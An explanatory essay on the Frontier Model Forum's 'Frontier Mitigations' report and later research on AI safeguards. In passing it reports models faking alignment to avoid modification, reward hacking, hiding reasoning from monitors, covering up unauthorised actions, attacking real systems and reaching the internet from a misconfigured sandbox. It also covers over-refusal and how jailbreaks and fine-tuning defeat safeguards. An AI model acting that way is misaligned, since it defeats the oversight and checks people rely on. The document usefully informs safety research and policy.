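# The Frontier Model Forum's Frontier Mitigations Report and Its Categories of AI Safeguards

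## What is the Frontier Mitigations report, and why was it written?

*Frontier Mitigations* is a 23-page technical report on safeguards against severe harm from the most capable AI models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build such models, published it on 30 June 2025. In it, the Forum describes five categories of safeguards that its members use or are researching, sets out their known weaknesses, and explains how developers test whether they work. The Forum usually calls a safeguard a "mitigation", meaning any measure a developer takes to reduce the risk of severe harm from a model.

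By that date all six members had published policies promising such safeguards once their models became dangerous enough. The policies differed in vocabulary and method. The Forum wrote the report, one of a series, to describe what it takes to carry them out.

### The Forum and its members

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and the Forum announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. According to the Forum's *Our mission* page, it is a non-profit under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business associations. Member firms fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which are modest sums for companies of this size. Judging by the job titles in the same report,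 at least four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs.

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company has to show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum's *Membership* page (June 2025 version) also requires published guidelines on evaluating and mitigating risks, review processes that can delay or suspend a release, and at least three years of financial support. For membership purposes, a frontier model is a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so a company slightly behind the leader can still qualify.

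Six is still the best count of the Forum's members, though there is some doubt. Meserole (2026), in *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*, named Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI when he appeared before a US House of Representatives subcommittee on 4 June 2026. He is the Forum's executive director, so his list is good evidence for that date. In August 2026 the Frontier Model Forum home page showed only the four founders, which can hardly be a full list, because Amazon was still contributing to the Forum's work later in the year. It was helping with a scheme for rating jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes executives at five of the six firms in support, but nobody from Meta. The missing quotation is weak evidence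 that Meta has left.

### Frontier AI frameworks

The underlying policies are frontier AI frameworks, which developers publish to set out how they will manage severe risks from their most advanced models. The Forum used to call them "frontier AI safety frameworks". Their central promise is that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the developer will add safeguards or hold the model back until they are in place. The Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) traces the idea to late 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI published a first Preparedness Framework, and the research organisation METR published a primer on such policies.

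Governments then helped to spread it. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the Frontier Model Forum describes as a formal commitment to develop and publish frameworks. By April 2025, 12 major developers had published one. Six were Forum members, and the other six were Cohere, G42, Magic, NAVER, NVIDIA and xAI. *Frontier Mitigations* mostly doesn't cover the practices of those other six, because it uses "developers" to mean primarily the Forum's own members.

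The frameworks have much the same structure. Each developer states which severe risks it will look for, what level of ability counts as dangerous, how it will test for that ability, what safeguards it will then apply and who in the company is responsible. But the Frontier Model Forum found "significant variation" in how companies implement them. It started the report series to inform outsiders about current practice and to support work on standards.

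Why a separate policy at all, when these companies already have general rules for managing AI risk? The Frontier Model Forum answers with four features that make a risk fit for a framework:

- The model adds to the danger, beyond what a search engine or another existing tool already offers.
- The harm would be severe and widespread, with many people hurt or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
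- A credible path leads to the harm, even if nobody thinks it likely.
- The harm could arrive at once or prove irreversible, which leaves little time to react.

The argument for acting early depends mostly on that last feature, because a developer cannot reverse an epidemic the way it can fix an ordinary product fault after complaints come in.

*Frontier Mitigations* covers three domains of risk on which the Forum sees agreement forming. The first is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, where a model could give less skilled people knowledge that only well-resourced groups had before. The second is advanced cyber attacks, especially on critical infrastructure. The third is autonomous behaviour, where a model might pursue aims its developers never intended, or carry out AI research and improve itself faster than anyone could supervise. The Forum concedes that this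 third domain has no historical precedent and no established method of assessment. Every member's framework covers at least two of the three domains.

### From a dangerous ability to a release decision

The Frontier Model Forum describes a two-stage process, a capability assessment followed by a mitigation assessment.

A company has trained a new model and wants to offer it to the public. Before testing, its staff and outside biologists work out how somebody might misuse it. They focus on a person with moderate laboratory skill trying to produce a known pathogen, and list the steps where that person would normally get stuck. The company uses this analysis to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers further safeguards or assessment. Meta's framework, for instance, lists "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an ability that could enable a biological weapons scenario.

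The company then tests the model, perhaps with the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions on practical troubleshooting in virus research. SecureBio developed the test with money from a fund that the Forum supports. If the model does well on this and other tests, the company may conclude that it would give the would-be attacker substantial help, which means the model has crossed the threshold. The company may still be able to release the model, but under its framework it has to do more first.

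In the second stage, the company adds safeguards. It trains the model to refuse requests for help with dangerous pathogens. It runs classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, on users' messages and the model's answers. It reserves a less restricted version for vaccine researchers whose identities it has checked. Then it pays specialists to try to get past these safeguards. The company has to judge whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the safeguards in place, is low enough for release. If it is too high, the company can strengthen the safeguards, offer the model to fewer people or withhold it.

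Using several layers in this way is known as defence in depth. When one safeguard fails, another should still prevent the harm. How much a second layer adds depends on whether the layers fail together. Suppose refusal training and the classifier each stop 90 per cent of dangerous requests. If their failures are independent, one request in a hundred gets through both. If the same disguised wording fools both, the classifier adds nothing and one in ten gets through. Developers therefore have good reason to test safeguards together as well as separately, and the Frontier Model Forum notes that combined tests can expose weaknesses in parts that work properly on their own. Layers can also substitute for one another. A model that refuses dangerous requests more reliably may need fewer restrictions on who can use it.

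Estimating residual risk is the least exact part of the process. Engineers in the nuclear industry can often estimate risk from the past failure rates of components. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates for frontier AI are more qualitative, and that any numbers developers give often come from expert opinion. Developers also disagree about what to measure the risk against. Some use a fixed baseline, comparing their model with the world at a set date. Anthropic's framework used 2023 for assessing risk before safeguards. Others use a marginal baseline, which counts only the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available.

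The choice between a marginal and a fixed standard could decide the imaginary case. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weak safeguards, the new model adds little risk by a marginal standard but a great deal by a fixed one. The Forum says that fixed standards could hold back a careful company while others go ahead, and that marginal ones allow "risk creep", in which many small increases, each acceptable alone, add up to a large one. It doesn't choose between them, so two companies could follow the same two stages, get the same test results and reach opposite decisions about release.

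### What the report covers and leaves out

*Frontier Mitigations* is the third of five technical reports on the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page.

| Report | Date |
|---|---|
| *Frontier Capability Assessments* | 22 April 2025 |
| *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* | 18 June 2025 |
| *Frontier Mitigations* | 30 June 2025 |
| *Third-Party Assessments* | 4 August 2025 |
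| *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* | 13 February 2026 |

The Forum announced the first four subjects together in April 2025 and added the cyber report later. The page shows no revised edition of *Frontier Mitigations*, so the report describes members' practices as of mid-2025, a long time ago in this field.

*Frontier Mitigations* covers only safeguards that act on a model, such as refusal training, or on the system around it, such as classifiers and identity checks. It leaves out setting thresholds, testing models for dangerous abilities and bringing in outside assessors because each of these has its own report.

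The Frontier Model Forum also states that the report does not cover "organizational security, risk governance, and safety culture", and it points to no companion report in the series for these topics. Organisational security means protecting a company's systems and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and tampering. Risk governance concerns who in the company makes decisions about risk and who checks them. Safety culture is, roughly, whether staff take safety seriously in their daily work and feel able to raise concerns. The Forum has written about security elsewhere, beginning with an issue brief in July 2024.

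Leaving security out makes the report simpler but less complete. In the imaginary case, a thief who copied the model's weights could run it without the classifiers and identity checks, and could probably train away the refusals. The company's residual risk therefore depends partly on its protection against theft, which matters to anyone comparing companies' safeguards. The Forum recognises this link when it describes early attempts to model residual risk, which take the surrounding infrastructure security into account.

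### A description with hopes of a standard

*Frontier Mitigations* sets no requirements for companies. The Forum describes the contents as "current, emerging and experimental mitigation practices", says that other approaches are equally valid, and warns that some of the techniques will not suit a given model. It words most of its suggestions as options. For example, developers "may" release a powerful model in stages, and they "might consider" robust identity checks when they offer a version with weaker safeguards. The Forum is firmer in a few places, writing that developers should combine data filtering (removing dangerous material from training data) with other safeguards, and that it is important to verify that safeguards reduce risk to acceptable levels. It sets no numerical target for either and no consequence for falling short.

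The report describes both techniques that members already use and techniques they are only researching, and the Forum does not always make clear which is which. A safeguard's inclusion in the report therefore does not prove that any particular company has implemented it.

As well as describing mitigations, the Forum hopes to make practice more consistent across companies. On the report's last page, it invites people interested in "further refining and harmonizing the implementation of safety frameworks" to get in touch. When it introduced the series, it said that harmonising would create clear and consistent expectations about adequate practice and allow meaningful comparisons between different companies' assurances. The Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* page goes further, listing standardised evaluation protocols and reporting requirements among the workstream's aims.

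Shared categories are the easiest part of that programme, since a company can adopt them without changing its practices. More binding rules may come from a different body. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relayed a report by the news site The Information that three of the Forum's founders want to launch a self-regulatory organisation by early 2027, modelled on FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and certify outside auditors, though the three companies had not yet said how it would enforce the standards.

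## What are the report's five categories of safeguards, and how do they work?

The Frontier Model Forum sorts safeguards by what they act on. Capability limitation changes the knowledge a model contains, and behavioural alignment changes how it responds. Detection and intervention covers the programs and people that monitor a model in use. Access control determines who can use the model and what the model can access. Supporting ecosystem measures help others, such as health agencies and DNA manufacturers, defend themselves.

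The would-be attacker from the imaginary case can show how these safeguards fit together. Suppose he keeps failing at one step in producing a dangerous virus and asks the company's AI model what he is doing wrong. The model runs on the company's own servers, so his question and the model's answer both pass through systems the company controls.

### Capability limitation

Capability limitation aims to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by changing its training or its weights. If this worked perfectly, the model would have no useful answer to give the man, however he worded his question.

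The main technique is data filtering. Keyword lists catch documents that contain particular terms, and classifiers pick out documents by their content. The Forum sees several difficulties with filtering. Much of the relevant knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it has both harmless and harmful applications, so removing all of it would also make the model far less useful for vaccine research. A model may piece together a dangerous method from harmless facts that the filter let through. Somebody can also restore the missing knowledge by including it in a prompt or by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on chosen examples.

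There was little public research on filtering training data when the Forum wrote its report, but *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) soon added to it. The researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of the leading companies. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list, and a small classifier could then clear the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing power as training and did not measurably reduce the models' performance on unrelated subjects. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. As the Forum expected, the filtered models could still use an answer when the researchers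 included a passage containing it in the prompt.

In the same month, Anthropic published *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). Removing text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data cut a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering removed about a third of the model's margin above chance. But the unfiltered model scored so close to chance that the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

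Filtering individual tokens from training data instead of whole documents seems to ease the dual-use problem. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Token filtering removed less knowledge of the neighbouring biology for the same reduction in medical ability. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training compute to match the token-filtered model's medical ability, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. Filtered models were also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which is evidence against the worry that a model has to understand a danger to refuse to discuss it.

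In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) tested how durable data filtering is in specialised models that learn from protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made models of at least the two largest sizes worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins, and barely affected performance on other proteins. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for at most about $80 of computing time. They also estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. Both figures assume that the attacker already has suitable data and knows how to fine-tune a model, and these requirements may be a larger obstacle than the cost of computing.

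On this evidence, the Forum was too pessimistic about how much filtering reduces a model's usefulness, but right that people can undo it. O'Brien himself has written that filtering alone is insufficient for open-weight models, and that he worries companies are treating it as a robust solution. At least one Forum member, OpenAI, uses filtering. It wrote in the documentation for its 2025 open-weight model that it had filtered out hazardous biosecurity knowledge, according to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025).

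The Forum describes two other techniques as exploratory. Targeted unlearning is an attempt to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, for instance by fine-tuning it on data that overwrites that knowledge. The Forum warns that a little more fine-tuning may restore the knowledge, or that the model may reconstruct it from related facts. Model distillation uses a larger model to train a specialised one. The specialised model might be excellent at medical diagnosis but have no useful knowledge of weapons. However, a developer would need many such models to cover everything customers want.

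Newer research offers a way to avoid building many models. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a method in which dangerous text updates only a reserved group of the model's parameters during training, which the developer then sets to zero. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* reports a later version, called GRAM, which gives each subject its own removable module. With four subjects, one training run produced a model that a developer could configure in 16 ways. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering the data and was about as resistant to fine-tuning. Unlearning was easy to reverse in the same experiments, as the Forum had warned. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure that it ever will.

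So the man's question will probably reach a model that knows something useful. The Forum acknowledges that developers rely more on safeguards they apply after training.

### Behavioural alignment

Behavioural alignment leaves the knowledge in place and trains the model not to use it for harm. In supervised fine-tuning, developers assemble examples of good behaviour, including refusals, and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers to the same question, and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Developers can also have AI systems grade the answers against written principles, as in Anthropic's Constitutional AI and OpenAI's deliberative alignment. AI grading scales better than human grading. Most developers now combine these methods.

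A model with this training would normally refuse to help the man. But the information he wants would still be in the model, and most of the weaknesses that the Forum lists follow from that. A few dozen harmful examples can be enough to undo the training, and jailbreaks can get round it without changing the model. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that jailbreaks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against a model protected only by its safety training. Because these were deliberate attacks, we can infer little about ordinary use from the figure, but it is a bad result for anyone relying on refusals alone. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) cite the weakness of refusal training in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* as their reason for working on monitoring instead.

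Training a model more heavily to resist jailbreaks can cause over-refusal, where it turns down legitimate requests such as medical questions. A vaccine researcher stuck at the same laboratory step as the man might also be refused.

Other problems come from the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to increase. If graders prefer long answers, the model may learn to pad its answers. It may also learn a goal that happens to earn high scores in training but leads to different behaviour elsewhere. Or it may pretend to share its developers' aims so that they won't modify it further. The Forum admits that developers have no reliable way to measure how well alignment has worked.

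In mid-2025 the Forum could treat much of this as hypothetical. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports actual cases in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models.

### Detection and intervention

Suppose the man finds a wording that gets past the refusal training. The company can still catch him by running automated checks on what he types and what the model writes back. These checks can also cover his earlier conversations, the model's written reasoning, and its activations, which are the numbers the model computes internally as it works. Developers can use the checks to look for a model that is misbehaving on its own as well as for a user with bad intentions.

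The Forum discusses three main kinds of detector:

| | Prompted classifier | Custom-trained classifier | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it is | A general language model with instructions to judge whether text is harmful | A language model that the developer has fine-tuned for this one job | A simple formula that scores the main model's activations |
| Running cost and delay | Usually the highest, and they grow with traffic | Usually lower, and fast enough to check an answer as the model writes it | Very low |
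| Accuracy | Can be high, but falls with smaller, cheaper models | Good at fine distinctions when the training rules define both harmful and harmless content | Can catch problems that don't show in the text, but may miss unfamiliar or complex cases |
| Set-up | Easy to write and change | Slow and complex to develop | Quick to train, but each new model version generally needs a new probe |

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the main model has already computed. In the simplest case, the probe takes the activations *x* at one token, multiplies each by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability of harm: *p* = σ(*w*·*x* + *b*). Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is the constant, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The developer then chooses how to combine the scores for all the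 tokens, and how high the result has to be before the system acts.

The Forum's assessment of probes now looks out of date. Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyber attacks, and their best ones performed about as well as a prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. They did find the weakness that the Forum mentions. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones until the researchers changed how the probes combined scores. The best results came from having the probe decide the clear cases and pass the uncertain ones, about 8 per cent, to the language model. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide. Google has since put probes into its public Gemini products. However, the techniques did not significantly reduce the success of jailbreaks by attackers who adapt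 to them.

Anthropic arrived at a similar design, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). A probe screens every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a stronger stage, which combines a probe with a custom-trained classifier. That classifier judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. Anthropic's first version, which the Forum cites as a success, added 23.7 per cent to computing costs and increased refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version adds about 1 per cent to computing costs, by Anthropic's estimate, and wrongly refuses about one harmless query in 2,000.

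In 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one serious vulnerability in the new system and no universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most of the dangerous questions in a field. This is strong evidence that the system resists such attacks, but such testing can miss jailbreaks. Paid testers also found no fully effective universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but experts outside the testing programme then found some, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

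Prompted classifiers also now need less compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic has run since June 2026. After each answer, the system prompts Claude to report whether the conversation involves a harmful request and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. The system flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier had flagged, and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The comparison can't reveal misuse that both systems miss. The false-positive rate would be far too high for blocking answers, but it is tolerable for deciding what human reviewers should read first. The system has already found large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had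 missed.

The Forum says human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software, and gives the example of Microsoft employees who check flagged content on the company's Azure OpenAI Service. But human review is slow and expensive to scale, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations. The response to a detected case depends on how serious it looks. If the man has asked one borderline question, the company might only block the answer. If his history shows a sustained effort to produce a virus, it might end his session, send the case to a reviewer or, in the worst cases, contact the police.

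Monitoring a model for its own misbehaviour has become harder since the Forum's report. The Forum saw promise in reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, but warned that models might learn to hide their intentions there. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. He therefore thinks monitors that examine activations directly are needed more urgently.

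Natural language autoencoders are one such tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train one language model to describe an activation in words and a second to reconstruct the activation from the description. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must have captured something real. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested and did not say so. The training doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, though, so an auditor has to confirm them by other means. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood.

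### Access control

So far the company has treated the man like any other user. Under access control, a developer keeps its most permissive model for people whose identity and purpose it has checked. The vaccine researcher could apply, show where she works and get an answer to the question that the public model refuses. The man could get that answer only by taking over her account or posing as someone like her. The Forum therefore suggests that developers might require approved users to follow good security practice, and might watch for signs of a stolen account, such as logins from unexpected places. It also accepts that close monitoring may be wrong for some of these users, such as those who work with classified material. Users give up some privacy in identity checks, which also slow down legitimate research.

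A model trained on filtered data can still use knowledge that someone supplies in the prompt. This is a weakness of data filtering, but tiered access could make it useful. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could connect the model to a database of dual-use material only for trusted users.

Developers can also release a model in stages. They might begin with a small group of closely supervised partners, move on to verified businesses and academics, and open the model to the public once the safeguards have held up. If questions like the man's get past the safeguards in the early stages, the company can find out while the model has few users.

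The Forum includes limits on the model itself in this category. A developer can run the model in a sandbox, a closed environment without free access to the internet or sensitive files. The developer can also require a person's approval before the model runs code, or limit how long it works alone. According to the Forum, these controls can limit harm even if every other safeguard fails.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the tests, and the sandbox was the safeguard that mattered most. It failed through human error when a configuration mistake in an outside evaluator's environment gave the models a route to the internet. Anthropic blames its operational security,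 and also the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

### Supporting ecosystem

Suppose every safeguard has failed and the man has his answer. He still has to make the virus, and other people may be able to stop him. If he orders DNA from a manufacturer, a screening system could recognise the sequence as dangerous. If he succeeds and people fall ill, wastewater monitoring could reveal the outbreak early, and good protective equipment could slow it.

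The Forum's last category covers what AI developers can do to support such defences. They can share their analyses of likely threats, and fund or build defensive tools, such as software that finds vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure before attackers do. They can also set up channels for warning the authorities. In this case, the company might report the man's conversations to a government agency, or alert other developers to the kind of help he wanted.

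The Forum says less about the limits of these measures than about those of any other category. It acknowledges that developers may often not be the main actors in society's defences, and that information detailed enough to help defenders could also guide attackers. It does not estimate how much risk the measures remove. Their one clear advantage is that they can work against an attacker who never uses the company's systems.

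### What an open-weight release removes

If a developer releases an open-weight model, the man can download it and run it on hardware he controls, without using the company's servers.

Someone who downloads a model's openly released weights is as free of the company's safeguards as someone who stole them. The developer may publish a classifier alongside the model, but safety classifiers "can simply be removed", as Maiwald and colleagues put it. The developer also can't recall the model, because it has no control over the copies people have already made.

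The Forum says only that open-weight developers "may have different practices" and that businesses building on such models can add their own classifiers and monitoring. These measures protect the customers of responsible businesses but do nothing to stop the man. Apart from defences in the outside world, data filtering is the safeguard most likely to slow him down, which is why so much of the recent research on it concerns open-weight models. The developer can still stage the release by first offering the model through its own servers, but only until it publishes the weights.

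## Do the categories make companies' commitments comparable?

The categories make companies' commitments a little easier to compare. The best evidence is a brief on the use of AI to make biological weapons, *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), which the Frontier Model Forum published a month after *Frontier Mitigations*. The brief uses the same five categories, but this time the Forum also checked the techniques against its members' frontier AI frameworks. It marked whether all or only some of the frameworks mention each technique, and whether the technique is still experimental.

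| Category | In all members' frameworks | In some | Experimental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limitation | None | Data filtering, targeted unlearning | Targeted unlearning, model distillation, false learning |
| Behavioural alignment | Refusal training (from examples and from human feedback) | Training on feedback from AI systems | Adversarial training |
| Detection and intervention | Automated input and output monitoring | Custom-trained classifiers, abuse monitoring | Context-aware access control, tar-pitting |
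| Access control | None | Staged deployment, sanctions screening | User verification, limits on the use of biological tools |
| Supporting ecosystem | No marks | No marks | No marks |

A few of these techniques are new to the list. False learning means training a model on plausible but wrong instructions, so that an attacker who gets an answer still fails. Adversarial training uses attacks on the model as training examples. Tar-pitting means secretly slowing down the system's answers or making them worse once it detects harmful use.

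The table's marks show that every member's framework mentions refusal training and automated monitoring, so an outsider would notice if a member dropped either. The Forum would have struggled to make the table without common names for the techniques, because the companies word their policies so differently.

But the marks describe the members as a group. "Some" could mean one framework or five, and the Frontier Model Forum doesn't name the companies. Someone who wants to know whether Meta or Microsoft has promised data filtering still has to read both frameworks. The marks also record what companies have written, which may differ from what they do. The Forum says separately, though, that refusal training and automated monitoring are in common use.

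At least one of the Forum's marks looks wrong. The Forum marks adversarial training as experimental only, but a footnote in the same brief lists it among the techniques OpenAI's framework specifies. It should probably have both marks, as targeted unlearning does.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), published in February, uses the same five categories but omits the marks. It also replaces the entry for automated monitoring with prompted classifiers, linear probes and static analysis tools that scan the code a model writes for known weaknesses. The new entries describe the technology better, but they don't show which of these tools all six members have promised to use, or whether any member's promises changed in the half-year between the two reports.

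### Where the categories overlap

In both documents, the Forum defines the detection and intervention category as relying on automated methods but also includes manual abuse monitoring in it. This inconsistency is harmless, since readers are unlikely to look for human reviewers in any other category.

Commitments on access control are harder to compare because the Frontier Model Forum classifies similar safeguards differently. In the biology brief, it lists user verification under access control, but it lists context-aware access control, which restricts abilities according to the user's credentials and situation, under monitoring. The two are nearly the same safeguard. In the cyber report, the Forum lists trusted-access programmes, which give vetted defenders tiered access to stronger capabilities, under ecosystem measures. *Frontier Mitigations* had treated tiered access as a form of access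 control.

The confusion arises because the first four categories are defined by how safeguards work, while the ecosystem category is defined by whom they help. A programme that restricts access in order to help defenders therefore fits both kinds of category.

If two companies run identical trusted-access programmes, one might report its programme as access control and the other as an ecosystem measure. A reader comparing the companies by category would see a difference where none exists. Comparing individual techniques, regardless of category, is safer.

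### Strength, trigger and evidence

Even a perfectly sorted list of safeguards would leave out most of what readers need to compare companies' commitments. The biology brief's entry for automated monitoring covers methods from simple keyword detection to analysis of meaning, so a company that scans for a few dozen words and one that runs a trained classifier could both claim to use it. Readers also can't tell from the entry when a company would turn the monitoring on, or what evidence it has that the monitoring works.

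G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company outside the Forum, organises its commitments differently, with one scale for misuse of a deployed model and another for model theft. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) quote both scales at length in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Level | Goal for deployment safeguards | Goal for security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No new safeguards needed | No new safeguards needed, and G42 may release the model openly |
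| 2 | A determined user cannot reliably get advice on weapons of mass destruction or automate powerful cyber attacks | Criminals, terrorists and state-sponsored groups are highly unlikely to obtain the weights |
| 3 | Safeguards withstand sophisticated jailbreaks | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |
| 4 | Safeguards withstand concerted jailbreak attempts with state support | Security withstands concerted attempts at theft with state support |

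G42 states how strong each level is and when a model needs Level 2. A model reaches G42's biological threshold if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, and it then needs Level 2 for both deployment and security. The deployment measures include real-time classifiers, regular robustness tests, later review of stored conversations and a gradual rollout. G42 must restrict the model's release if it can't reach the required deployment level, and must stop developing the model's capabilities if it can't reach the required security level.

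G42 has not tied Levels 3 and 4 of its scales to any particular threshold, and it has not yet chosen measures for Level 4. The security goals for those two levels are nearly identical, and the labels on G42's website, "Encrypted Zero-Trust" and "Maximum Fortress", don't explain the difference. Stelling and colleagues also found no proof that the deployment measures would achieve their goals. They point out that companies behind the frontier may face less pressure to carry out their promises, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. Still, a reader can tell what G42 is aiming for and roughly when it has to act.

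The Forum has made such a comparison, but only for triggers. Its cyber report names each member and lists its capability thresholds. Amazon's threshold covers substantial help to a moderately skilled attacker. One of Meta's covers a fully automated break-in to a well-protected corporate network. Microsoft grades its models from low to critical. The Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" leave companies to use their own judgement and may make their standards harder to compare. The table is still more useful than the marks in the biology brief because readers can see which company promised what. A similar table of safeguards would help, but the Forum hasn't published one.

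A list of techniques can also hide a change in a company's promises. Versions 2.0 and 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework would both be listed as including monitoring, but their commitments differ. Version 2.0 named the evidence that monitoring after release should use, including misuse incidents and continued testing. In version 3.0, Stelling and colleagues found only a general reference to "post-market monitoring". The company had also promised to update its safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough to use, but in version 3.0 it wrote that it might do so if monitoring showed a need.

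### The missing category

None of the five categories covers organisational security, although almost every company makes commitments about it. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), 11 of the 12 published frameworks, all but Naver's, cover the security of model weights. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) has separate headings for security and deployment mitigations, once for misuse and again for the risks from automated AI research and misaligned models.

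Security is also where companies' commitments differ most. Stelling and colleagues' scores for security measures range from 0 per cent for xAI and Naver to 74 per cent for Amazon, while their scores for safeguards against misuse range only from 10 to 40 per cent. Amazon devotes nearly three pages of its framework to security and names particular encryption standards. Meta's security measures scored 10 per cent. Comparing the two companies by the Forum's categories would not show this difference.

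The gap between the top scores may exist because security teams can borrow established practices from ordinary cybersecurity, while people who design safeguards against misuse have less to copy. Security also has an outside scale, a set of levels from the research organisation RAND, which Google DeepMind uses in its framework. Security safeguards would therefore probably be the easiest to compare, but the Forum left them out.

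### How outsiders compare companies

Stelling and colleagues did not use the Forum's categories. They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and applied them to all 12 published frameworks. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them with safeguards, and governance. Each criterion gets a score from 0 to 100 per cent, and a firm promise ("we will") earns more than a tentative one ("we may consider"). These are the results for the Forum's six members and G42:

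| Company | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| Amazon | 18% | 23% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 28% | 25% |

The median score for the 12 companies was 18 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest at 8 per cent. A company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54 per cent, so the frameworks have different strengths and no company has combined them. Not all of these strengths are visible in the totals. For example, Amazon has the highest security score but only a median total.

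These graders treat a list of techniques as a small part of a commitment. Most of the techniques in the Forum's categories count towards a single item, deployment measures, which makes up 35 per cent of half of the risk treatment group, or about 4 per cent of the total. Other criteria cover how strong the safeguards must be, what triggers them, and who can overrule a decision to release.

The scores call for some caution. Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework, so G42's third place needs extra scrutiny. They published their reasons and the relevant quotations for every score, so readers can check them. They graded whether a commitment exists and how fully a company describes it, so a company could score well with a threshold too high to catch a dangerous model. The results are also becoming outdated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version they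 graded with one that drops its promise to pause development unilaterally.

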